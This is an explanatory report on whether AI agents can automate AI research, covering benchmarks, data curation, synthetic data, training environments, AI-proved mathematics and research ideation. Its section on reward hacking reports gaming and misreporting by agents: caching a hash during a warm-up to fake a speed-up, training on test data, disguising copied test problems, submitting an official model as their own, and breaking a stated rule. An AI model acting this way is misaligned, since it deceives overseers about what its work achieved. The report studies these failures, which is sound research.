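Xu and colleagues tested 17 models, with three attempts per task. Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.68, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.50. The quality of an agent's first solution mattered less than whether it kept measuring and revising. Opus 4.6 typically took 57 steps, compared with 12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 often submitted after little exploration, while DeepSeek V4 Pro often ran out of time without submitting anything. In one attempt, Qwen 3.6 Plus discarded its best solution after misclassifying it as a rule violation.

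Persistence may partly result from ability, since a model that keeps finding improvements has more reason to continue. It also depends on the scaffold. On 25 of the tasks, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored an average of 0.21 with a lightweight scaffold and 0.64 with one that included instructions not to submit the first working solution.

Individual demonstrations are hard to interpret. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released "autoresearch", in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model and keeps the changes that improve the result. Xu and colleagues count it among the most impressive examples of this loop, but note that its software and search strategy are so closely integrated that it is hard to tell how much the model behind the agent contributed.

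### Where agents do well and badly

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models three times on each of AutoLab's 36 tasks, for a total of 756 attempts. The models were among the newest available in June 2026, though stronger ones have come out since. Their scores are not comparable with those from the first study, which used the same tasks but a different scaffold. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, averaged 0.50 in the first study and 0.65 in this one.

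| Family | Tasks | Example | Average of the seven models | Best model | Weakest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 10 | Designing an efficient sorting network | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Model development | 7 | Choosing data for fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| System optimisation | 15 | Making a sorting program faster | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Chip code | 4 | Speeding up decompression on a graphics chip | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

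Agents are strongest on puzzles, which usually depend on one key insight, and weakest on chip code, where the models also differ most. The two families in the middle, system optimisation and model development, are harder to rank because they probably use different scoring scales for most of their tasks. System optimisation is mostly about speed, so a score of 0.55 is slightly better than the human solutions. If model development mostly uses the other scale, its score of 0.63 would be well short of the human solutions. Compared with people, agents may therefore be worse at improving models than at speeding up ordinary programs, even though their raw score is higher for model development.

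Li and colleagues also scored the agents from 0 to 1 on how early they found a good solution, how reliably their changes ran correctly, and how well they kept their gains and recovered from setbacks. On chip code, agents were slow to find good solutions (0.37) but kept their gains well (0.92). In model development, their changes almost always ran correctly (0.99), but they were much worse at keeping gains (0.74) than on chip code. This may be because training results are noisier than chip-code timings, which makes it harder to tell a real setback from random variation.

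The same model's scores could also vary widely between attempts. The best and worst models' average scores were 0.237 apart, but the gap shrank to 0.122 when Li and colleagues counted only each model's best of three attempts. A laboratory with a reliable verifier can therefore run a cheaper model several times and keep the best result. Three attempts with GPT-5.5 cost about $50 per task, and the best of them averaged 0.772. A single attempt with Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $90 and averaged 0.739.

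### What agents learn from their own experiments

To test whether agents benefit from knowing what they have already tried, Li and colleagues stopped runs near their midpoint and made two copies of each. One copy kept its memory and notes, while the other had only the current program. For six of the seven models, the copy with its memory made a better next step on average. The gain ranged from 0.04 for Opus 4.7 to 0.15 for the weaker LongCat-2.0, which suggests that weaker models depend more on trial and error.

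Memory sometimes hurt performance. In a cryptography task, DeepSeek V4 Pro had tried a strong method once, found it slow and given up on it. A copy without that memory tried the method again, wrote it correctly and overtook the copy that remembered, which had stayed with a weaker method. Human researchers make the same mistake when they reject an idea that failed because of a bug in their code.

Li and colleagues then had each model write down lessons from one task and use them on others. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved most, by an average of 0.09. Its lessons were mostly about checking results and returning to an earlier version after a failure, and its zero scores fell from 13 in 57 attempts to none. Opus 4.7's average score hardly changed. On one task it spent six rounds storing answers for reuse, a method that had worked before, even though the inputs in this task rarely repeated.

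Agents mostly improved programs by combining known techniques. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 classify 252 solutions, the best of three for each model and task. The largest group, 111 solutions, stacked several established optimisations on top of a standard approach. Only three solutions counted as new approaches after people reviewed the candidates. In one, Kimi K2.7 Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how each part of the picture moves and then correcting the errors. The components were familiar, but using them for this task was not standard. The low number is weak evidence of whether agents could have new ideas elsewhere, because a task with a known good solution and a time limit gives them little reason to take risks.

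### Repeating published results

Reproducing a published result is also an experiment with a fixed goal, since the paper states the result to match. In CORE-Bench (2024), an agent receives the code and data behind a paper and has to rerun the analysis. PaperBench (2025) is harder because the agent has to write the code for a machine-learning paper's experiments itself.

Rank and colleagues cite a related 2025 test based on the NanoGPT Speedrun. Agents received hints about improvements that people had already found, but the best agent recovered only 46% of the human speed-up. Those agents are now old, but the result shows that implementing a known improvement can still take a lot of work.

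A successful reproduction is useful to a laboratory that wants to build on a rival's paper. But it is weaker evidence of research ability than a new improvement, because someone else has already shown that the idea works. An agent that keeps failing at a reproduction can reasonably assume that its own code is at fault, whereas with a new idea it would also have to consider that the idea is wrong.

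### Raising the score without the improvement

METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed how an agent can cheat to raise its score, which researchers call reward hacking. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did this on an AutoLab task to speed up SHA-256, a standard calculation that turns a file into a short fingerprint. The scoring program does a warm-up before it starts the clock. Gemini wrote a program that stored the fingerprint during the warm-up and returned it once the clock was running. Gemini's best score rose by 0.62, but the calculation was no faster. The model had learned the trick on an earlier task and recorded it as a lesson worth reusing.

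The easiest way to cheat in PostTrainBench was to train on the test data, and Rank and colleagues report 23 cases of this across five agents. One agent, using MiniMax M2.5, trained its model ten times on all 448 science questions. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data, and in one case changed the function names to make the copies harder to recognise. An agent using Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train a working model and submitted the model's official version instead.

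Some violations may have been mistakes. The function-calling test questions are stored online in a file labelled "train". In another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it must not use OpenAI's paid service to generate training data, then used it for that about four and a half hours later. By then the rule had probably dropped out of its context window. A company can prevent this more reliably by withholding access to the service than by repeating the instruction.

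In Rank and colleagues' results, Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most violations, with 12 in 84 runs. They suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no violations, which is a reason to doubt this. Still, Gemini's behaviour on SHA-256 shows that a clean record on one benchmark doesn't carry over to another.

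Cheating can also be hard to distinguish from good practice. Opus 4.6 studied which function-calling questions its model got wrong and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. Engineers also look at a model's mistakes to decide what to teach it next, but they should then measure the result on questions they haven't looked at.

AutoLab has several defences against reward hacking. The final test uses inputs that the agent never sees, and an agent that changes a protected file scores zero. Before releasing the tasks, Xu and colleagues had another agent search for shortcuts, and they fixed or removed the tasks where it found one. Nevertheless, Li and colleagues found that 16 of their 252 best solutions exploited the evaluation, five times the number that contained a new approach. GPT-5.5 produced half of the 16. A successful cheat often has the highest score, so picking the best of several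 attempts makes the problem worse, and someone still has to read the winning solution before using it.

### What a fixed goal leaves out

In all of these benchmarks, someone else had already done part of the research by choosing a goal and a way to measure it. A team that post-trains a real product has to improve many abilities at once and decide how much of one to give up for another. An agent that trains a model only for function calling could make the model worse at conversation without lowering the benchmark score. The 89% result for Gemma therefore doesn't mean the agent made a better model than Google's.

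The experiments are also far smaller than those at a frontier company. PostTrainBench uses one chip and small models, and Xu and colleagues chose small models and short training runs so that agents could complete several rounds. A method that does better in these experiments may do worse in a longer run. Suppose recipe A reaches 30% after one hour of training and recipe B reaches 28%, but after a hundred hours A reaches 50% and B reaches 60%. An agent that only runs one-hour experiments will discard B, even if it measures both accurately.

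Testing a recipe at several sizes reduces this risk, but if each size needs ten times as much computing power as the one before, a test three sizes above the smallest needs a thousand times as much. An agent can therefore try hundreds of changes at the smallest size but only a few at the largest.

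## Can AI systems obtain and judge training data?

To prepare training data, a frontier company collects text and secures the right to use it, filters and mixes the text, generates synthetic examples, commissions work from experts, and builds reinforcement learning environments. AI systems already do much of the filtering and generating. They can also write environments, although most of their quick attempts are unusable. People still negotiate for data, manage the experts, and decide whether new data was worth having.

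Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D* and concluded that creating a dataset would be fairly easy to automate, but that it was unclear whether AI could improve an existing one. Later experiments suggest that improving a dataset is harder because it depends on knowing which data helps.

### Text and the right to use it

Pre-training relies heavily on public web pages. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, can collect them without any AI. AI agents can write and repair the crawler because they can quickly check whether it saved the right text, but they can't give a company permission to use that text.

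For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at frontier laboratories, newer laboratories and startups that build training environments. They report that Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its website and sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent. That dispute isn't about training data, but website owners can block data-collecting agents in the same way, however capable the agents are.

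Contracts for environments often run to six or seven figures per quarter, and two founders independently said exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. An agent could compare offers and draft the contract. But whether keeping a rival from training on the same tasks is worth the extra money depends on the company's private plans, and no test will show afterwards whether the company chose well. The seller also has to agree, and someone at the company has to take responsibility for the legal risk.

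### Filtering and mixing

A typical filtering pipeline removes duplicates and broken pages, has a small model score the rest for quality, and drops everything below a threshold. It also removes passages that overlap with benchmarks. The team then decides how much of the training data should be code, mathematics, conversation and so on, trains a small model on that mixture, and compares it with one trained on a different mixture.

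Programs can already do many of these steps, but it is still mostly people who choose which technique to use, adapt it to the data and decide when to try something else. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could make these choices. In the main experiment, an agent had ten rounds to pick 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that answers questions about pictures. In each round, the agent wrote a program to select examples, a fixed pipeline trained the model on them, and the agent saw the model's scores on eight benchmarks.

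| Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8 |
| 10,000 at random | 31.9 |
| 10,000 picked by the three strongest human-designed methods | 33.2, 33.3 and 33.6 |
| 10,000 picked by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 |
| The same agent, required to adapt published methods | 34.0 |
| All 665,000 | 37.1 |

Without guidance, the agent recovered 59% of the benefit of the full pool, (33.7 − 28.8) / (37.1 − 28.8), with 1.5% of the examples. It beat the human-designed methods by only 0.1 to 0.5 points, while its own results varied by about 0.3 between sessions. Its score is also the best of ten tries on the same benchmarks that guided it, so it is safer to conclude that the agent matched the human methods than that it beat them. It had a clearer lead in a smaller experiment on filtering image-caption pairs for pre-training, scoring 0.166, compared with 0.147 for the best existing filter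 and 0.134 for no filtering.

The unguided agent mostly adjusted quotas, for example by taking 2,250 examples from one source instead of 2,000. It tried a new type of strategy in only 27% of rounds, compared with 67% when Kang and colleagues required it to adapt a published method every time. The best guided session reached 34.9 by picking examples that were hard for the model and then discarding the hardest, which were probably incoherent. That beat two human-designed methods that used ten times as much data. But the worst guided session reached only 32.6, so a company would have to run several sessions and keep the best.

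Agents can also improve scores on the benchmarks they see without improving them elsewhere, so Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, kept some benchmarks hidden. A model trained on mathematics examples selected by agents solved 65.6% of hidden problems at least once in several attempts, compared with 59.7% for a model trained on a random selection. The difference in average success per attempt was much smaller, at 45.3% compared with 43.6%. The largest gain on any one contest was 13 percentage points, or four more problems out of 30. Later improvements on the visible benchmarks did not always carry over to the hidden ones.

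### How one model checks another's examples

Synthetic data is material that a model writes for another model, or for its own successor, to learn from. Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Autodata*, describe a method from Meta that tests each example before training. For questions about computer science, it works as follows:

1. A model reads a research paper and writes a question, a reference answer and a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain and how much each point counts.
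2. A checker rejects the question if the accompanying text gives away the answer or the rubric is poor.
3. The weak model that the data is meant to train answers three times, and a judge model scores the answers from 0 to 1.
4. If the weak model averages below 0.5, a much larger model also answers three times. It has to average at least 0.65 and lead by at least 0.2.
5. If the question fails, the first model learns why and writes another from a different angle.

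If the large model succeeds on a question, the question is less likely to be impossible, and if it does better than the weak model, that suggests the weak model has something to learn. An accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average. Most rejected questions were too easy. The loop produced 2,800 accepted questions from more than 10,000 papers, and 1,300 of those questions passed a final quality check.

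Training on these questions raised the weak model's score on similar ones from 0.37 to 0.63, while training on the same number of questions written without the loop raised it only to 0.50. This is a large gain over ordinary synthetic data, but Kulikov and colleagues did not compare the questions with ones written by people. The same model, Kimi K2.6, wrote the questions, supplied the reward during training and graded the final test. If Kimi gives higher scores to a certain style of answer, the trained model may have partly learned that style.

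### What happens without the checks

Training a model on a synthetic example that contains a wrong answer makes the model more likely to repeat that answer. If the model then generates the next dataset, the error can spread.

Model-written data can also lose variety. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare software bug. A model that reproduces this frequency exactly and writes 1,000 documents still has a 37% chance of never mentioning the bug, because 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If it never does, a successor trained only on those documents can't learn about the bug. Researchers call the damage that builds up over successive models "model collapse". Checking examples one by one can catch errors but not missing topics, so a company also has to compare the whole collection with real data, or keep real data in the mixture.

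*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that training data written by AI agents can improve a model or make it worse. Four agents wrote training data for a fixed model, trained it, studied the results and revised the data. The best agent raised the model's score on a coding benchmark from 12% to 46%, using worked examples generated by Claude Opus 4.8. On doctoral-level science questions, two of the four agents lowered the model's score from 61% to 56% and 52%. Of the 23 runs in which an agent kept revising its data after its best result, 18 ended with a worse one. Companies can limit the damage by keeping every trained version of the model.

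In a separate experiment, an agent running on Kimi K2.6 prepared training data for that same model. A faulty conversion program deleted the tool outputs, so the examples showed commands without their results. After training on them, the model solved 8% of a set of software tasks, down from 33%. After the agent repaired the data, the retrained model solved 21%. However, training on a single short example, which should have changed almost nothing, gave only 22%, so part of the fall from 33% may come from chance or from the training system. The difference between 22% and 8% is better evidence of bad data, although the agent had also changed the training settings.

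### What a good environment needs

*AutoGym* (2026) argues that environments increasingly hold back the training of agents, more than the learning algorithm does. An environment needs a clear task, a working setting such as a code repository or a copy of a website, and a verifier. The task also has to be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. A common training method has the model attempt a task several times, then compares each attempt's score *r* with the group's average. In simplified form, the adjustment for attempt *i* is

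A_i = r_i − r̄

Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If all attempts succeed or all fail, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted models to succeed at least 2 to 3% of the time.

If the verifier is flawed, the same arithmetic strengthens the wrong behaviour. Suppose a model has to fix a bug, but the repository's history still contains the later repair. Out of eight attempts, one fixes the bug properly, two copy the repair and five fail. The average score is 3/8, so each of the three "successes" gets +0.625, and training strengthens copying twice as much as fixing. Interviewees consistently named resistance to this kind of cheating as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said achieving it takes many rounds of testing.

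### Can models write the environments?

*RLVE* (2025) used 400 environments, all built by hand. It reports that quality was hard to maintain without people, partly because models struggled to design problems that, like sudoku, are hard to solve but easy to check. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that only 48.6% of the tasks in unchecked, model-written web environments could be carried out. On the rest, a model gets a low score because of a fault in the environment. Simple rules missed many of these faults, but training worked better after more thorough checks removed them.

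Developers have automated several such checks. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a model writes each task together with a program that inspects the website afterwards to see whether the agent succeeded. The system in *AutoEnv* (2025) discards an environment if a weaker model consistently outscores a stronger one, since the scores are then probably close to random. *AutoGym* defines the valid solutions in a plan before building the environment. Generating many candidates also helps. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), Cardenoso and Caarls found that the average model-written scoring rule fails, but the best of several runs can work well.

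Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, tested whether agents could write individual tasks to the standard of a professional data team. Each agent received an existing task and the records of a target model's six attempts at it. It then had to write a new task that would bring out the same weaknesses. Its score is a product:

score = gate × difficulty × quality

The gate is 0 if the task has a serious defect, such as a verifier that never checks the answer, and 1 otherwise. Difficulty is 1 only if the target model solves the new task in one to four of six attempts. Quality ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how many of the weaknesses the task exposes.

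With 45 minutes per task, none of the five agents averaged above 0.2, mainly because at least three quarters of their tasks were too easy or too hard. With 180 minutes, the best agent's average rose from 0.18 to 0.54. An agent can find out how hard a task is only by running the target model on it, so the best agent probably did poorly at 45 minutes in large part because it had too little time for this feedback.

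A usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69 in the agents' own computing, while Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual market price at $200 to $2,000. The comparison favors the agents, because their figure excludes the target model's runs and the judging, and each agent started from an existing task. Price may also matter less than quality. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing power per task, so a cheap but defective task can waste far more than it saves. Luo and colleagues didn't train a model on the new tasks, so it remains unknown whether training on them would fix the weaknesses they expose.

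### Experts and physical measurements

In fields such as law or creative writing, a program often can't recognise good work, so companies pay specialists to write examples, grade answers or draft rubrics. Models can do some of this. When Kulikov and colleagues applied their method to law, the first questions it drafted were too hard for the weak model, and the loop made them easier. But even when a question is the right difficulty, its rubric can reward bad legal advice, and it may take a lawyer to notice.

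One founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed said that finding experts is easier than managing them and controlling quality. A company has to keep contractors motivated, check their work and find out whether they have pasted in a model's answer, in which case the company has paid expert rates for unchecked synthetic data.

Physical measurements can be slow because the process being measured takes time. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) name biology as a field where progress might depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback. An agent could design an experiment in minutes, but if the cells take a week to grow, one set of equipment can run only about 52 experiments a year, one after another.

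### Did the new data help?

Luo and colleagues point out that a training run gives one score for a whole batch of data, which doesn't show what any single example contributed. Measuring that directly would mean retraining without the example, so a set of 1,300 questions would need 1,300 more runs. One human-designed method in Kang and colleagues' comparison estimates each example's influence instead, but selecting data this way took ten times as much computing as the final training.

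Small differences between datasets are also hard to detect. In the picture-question experiment, scores from random selections had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If scores for two data mixtures varied that much from run to run and their true averages differed by 0.1 points, a team would need about 72 runs of each mixture for the difference to reach two standard errors. An agent can launch and analyse those runs, but it still needs the compute for them.

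Small models need less compute for each run but, as with training recipes, their results may not hold at larger scale. Chan and colleagues consider it unsettled whether they do. They report that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and think better methods may follow.

### Will data limit automated AI research?

There is a reasonable case that a shortage of good training data will hold back AI research. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to produce useful demonstrations for models that surpass them. Barber and Denain describe creating good tasks and environments as a key bottleneck, and money alone may not remove it. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. That is small beside the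 $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026, yet suppliers still struggled to expand without losing quality.

The opposing argument is that AI research can generate much of its own feedback, as mathematics and coding already do. Chan and colleagues argue that agents doing AI research can quickly test changes and see which ones speed up their own progress. More computing power can also partly make up for a shortage of data. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, average results kept improving as the agent's search over the same pool of examples grew from 10 rounds to 50.

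This argument is strongest for work such as speeding up code, where tests are quick and fairly conclusive. It is weaker for choosing training data, even though that is also AI research. The agents in RSIBench-Data had plenty of feedback, but most of their searches ended with a worse result than the best one they had found. Feedback from AI research also mainly helps a model get better at AI research. It doesn't show whether a contract protects a client or a drug works in patients. A company could therefore automate much of its research and still need outside data to improve its models at law or medicine.

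## Can AI systems find new ideas and choose what to work on?

Having ideas involves three different kinds of work: proving a result from stated assumptions, proposing a method nobody has tried, and choosing which problem to spend the next few months on. AI systems became very good at proving results in 2026. They also propose sensible methods, but they respond poorly when the first experiments fail. Hardly anyone has tested how well they choose problems.

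### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has an almost ideal verifier in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A computer checks every step of a Lean proof and rejects any that doesn't follow. A model can therefore make thousands of wrong attempts and keep only the proofs that pass.

In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had been open for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an early version of its Astra model found the arguments, people wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean proofs have no gaps. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve.

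Larger claims followed in the autumn, and the amount of checking varies a great deal.

| Month in 2026 | Claimed result | State of checking by late November |
|---|---|---|
| August | Ten long-open problems (OpenAI) | Complete Lean proofs |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem, about fluid flow (OpenAI) | Lean proof, but it differs from the written paper |
| October | 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results (OpenAI) | Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results; three manuscripts withdrawn |
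| October | Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI) | Proofs published for experts to study |
| October | First half of the Yang–Mills problem, from physics (OpenAI) | Lean proof, which five physicists matched to the official problem |
| November | Riemann Hypothesis, about prime numbers (Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude) | Lean proof, which passed several independent checkers |

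Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so someone still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran the 17-million-line Riemann proof through several checkers within a day, but in the following week nobody outside the team had reported checking the statement. A committee of five physicists did check the statement for Yang–Mills. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* adds that the physicists don't claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written version of the proof.

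The Navier–Stokes result shows why the check matters. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, so OpenAI's model may have produced two different proofs.

The results in the 722 manuscripts are the least certain. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some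 proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Errors are most likely in the results without a Lean proof.

People also did some of the thinking. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann Hypothesis by steering the work towards a simpler version he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps that Alpöge says he can't yet fully explain.

### Theory about neural networks

A theorem about neural networks can be correct and still be of no use to the people who train them. Take a toy network with a single weight *w* whose error is ½λ*w*², where λ measures how sharply the error curve bends. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weight against the slope by a step size η, so each step turns *w* into

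(1 − ηλ)*w*

The weight approaches its best value, 0, whenever the step size η is positive and below 2/λ. If λ is 10, any step size under 0.2 works. A model could easily prove this in Lean.

In a real network, billions of weights interact and the curvature changes during training, so a step size that is safe at the start may be unsafe later. A theorist has to replace the fixed λ with an assumption that is simple enough to reason about and close enough to what happens in real networks. Lean can check the reasoning, but someone has to train networks and measure them to find out whether the assumption is close enough. This kind of theory therefore gets the same slow, noisy feedback as experimental work.

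The mathematical results are therefore only indirect evidence about AI research. *Understanding AI* suggests that solving mathematical problems resembles the mathematical optimisation that improves AI models, but that the skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

### What happens when someone tries the idea

In natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text, blinded reviewers once rated an AI system's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that the AI system had generated and filtered many ideas, while each person contributed only one. The reviewers also rated the ideas before anyone had tried them.

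In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each an anonymous research idea to carry out. People wrote 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. The researchers each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the central method. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the papers from 1 to 10.

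| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, the final difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

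Selection may explain part of the fall. A system that generates many ideas and keeps those that look best will tend to keep ideas that look better than they are. A laboratory that picks from thousands of proposals from agents by reading them would have the same problem.

Human scores in this study were also mostly a poor guide before the experiments to how ideas would score afterwards, and the AI ideas that had sounded most exciting tended to turn out less exciting than the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the scores don't describe current models, but it's probably still hard to judge an idea before anyone has tried it.

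### Where agents' ideas come from

Agents are better at recognising a broad problem than at finding a specific way to approach it. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) used 152 papers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had selected for talks. For each paper, they gave an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 the research direction and the earlier work the paper cites, and asked it for research ideas. A model then compared the ideas with the real paper, using a human-reviewed checklist.

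In its best idea for each paper, the agent fully matched 42% of the checklist items about the human researchers' problem, 16% of those about the gap in earlier work, and 12% of those about the method. Its experiment plans relied on common models and standard measures where the human researchers had chosen ones that suited their question.

About 78% of the agent's ideas mainly combined elements of the papers it had received. The researchers checked 20 cases by hand and found this pattern in 17 of the agent's ideas and none of the human ones. However, an idea that doesn't match the published one can be just as good. Combining known elements can also work very well. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's proofs joined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019.

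Thousands of agents in one laboratory may all propose similar ideas. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) measured how widely ideas within a research area differ from one another. The average was 0.554 for AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers. It was only 0.570 when the AI ideas came from different models, so a laboratory can't fully solve the problem by using several models.

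### Six days on an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions from two papers that human teams had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers. One question was how language models take on different personas, and how well people can control this. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike the data it was designed for.

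For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and separate funds for chips. Researchers who had written the two original papers then graded the agents' papers on a six-point scale, giving the persona paper a 2 and the detection paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty chip servers, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature without help. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' own initial ones, and the authors found a few minor results interesting. The serious problems began when early experiments failed.

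On the detection question, the agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, after small tests with artificial data. With about 110 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work, instead of designing a better test. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap". The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

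More criticism would probably not have helped. The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that human experts later considered most serious. The agents' own review system never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were honest but dull. Neither agent started over, although each had more than half of its $3,000 left at the end.

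Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. They had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less open to another approach. The agents had to submit something, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Some members of the core team say they doubt AI research will soon accelerate out of control, and they acknowledge that this view could have affected the design.

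A repeat of the detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software also produced no new contribution, which makes it less likely that the first setup was to blame. The agent did find a real dataset to work with, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on moving between hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

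### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested how well Claude models make a much smaller decision, which is what to do next in an investigation. It looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on problems such as a model's poor score on a benchmark. In each session, it picked a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher did.

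Over 129 such moments, the judge preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. It preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. Each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, so the improvement is probably real. The comparison is fair because all the models were tested on the same moments.

Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison with people is not fair. In every one of these moments, the researcher had made a choice that could have been better, so a model could win with any sensible alternative. To check the judge for bias, Anthropic also ran the test on another 127 moments in which the researcher's next step had been strong. In those moments, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

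The two results give a rough idea of how a model would do overall. If researchers go astray in a share *q* of these moments and choose well in the rest, the chance that the model's suggestion wins is

0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

This reaches 50% only when *q* is about 0.68, so Mythos Preview would beat the researchers on average only if they chose badly more than two thirds of the time. A proper estimate would also need to include ordinary moments, when the researcher's choice was neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

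Using Claude as the judge adds to the uncertainty. The judge knew the researcher's step had led to a detour, but nobody carried out the model's step, so the judge had to guess where it would have led. This favors a plausible suggestion over a choice known to have turned out badly. A judge from the same family of models may also favor the kind of step those models tend to suggest, although the 20% result shows it doesn't always. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews give too little weight to novelty. If so, the judge might choose a safe step over an unusual but valuable one.

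### Choosing the problem

People had chosen the topic in all of these tests. Even Anthropic's researchers had decided what to investigate before Claude suggested a next step. The small share of planning in the output of OpenAI's agents also doesn't show how well they would choose a topic.

OpenAI posed about 4,000 mathematics problems to its model and published the results the company considered significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had thought of some of the questions itself, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about this.

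Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in number theory and considered only seven relevant. For the other 23, Lean could at best confirm that the proofs were correct, not that the results were worth proving. One expert's opinion is weak evidence, and nobody knows how many of the questions came from the model.

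A fair test would have people and models each choose research problems, then give both sets of problems the same resources and compare the results months later. The test would be expensive, and a company running it would have to use some of its computing power on problems its own researchers had rejected.

### Is progress mostly trial and error?

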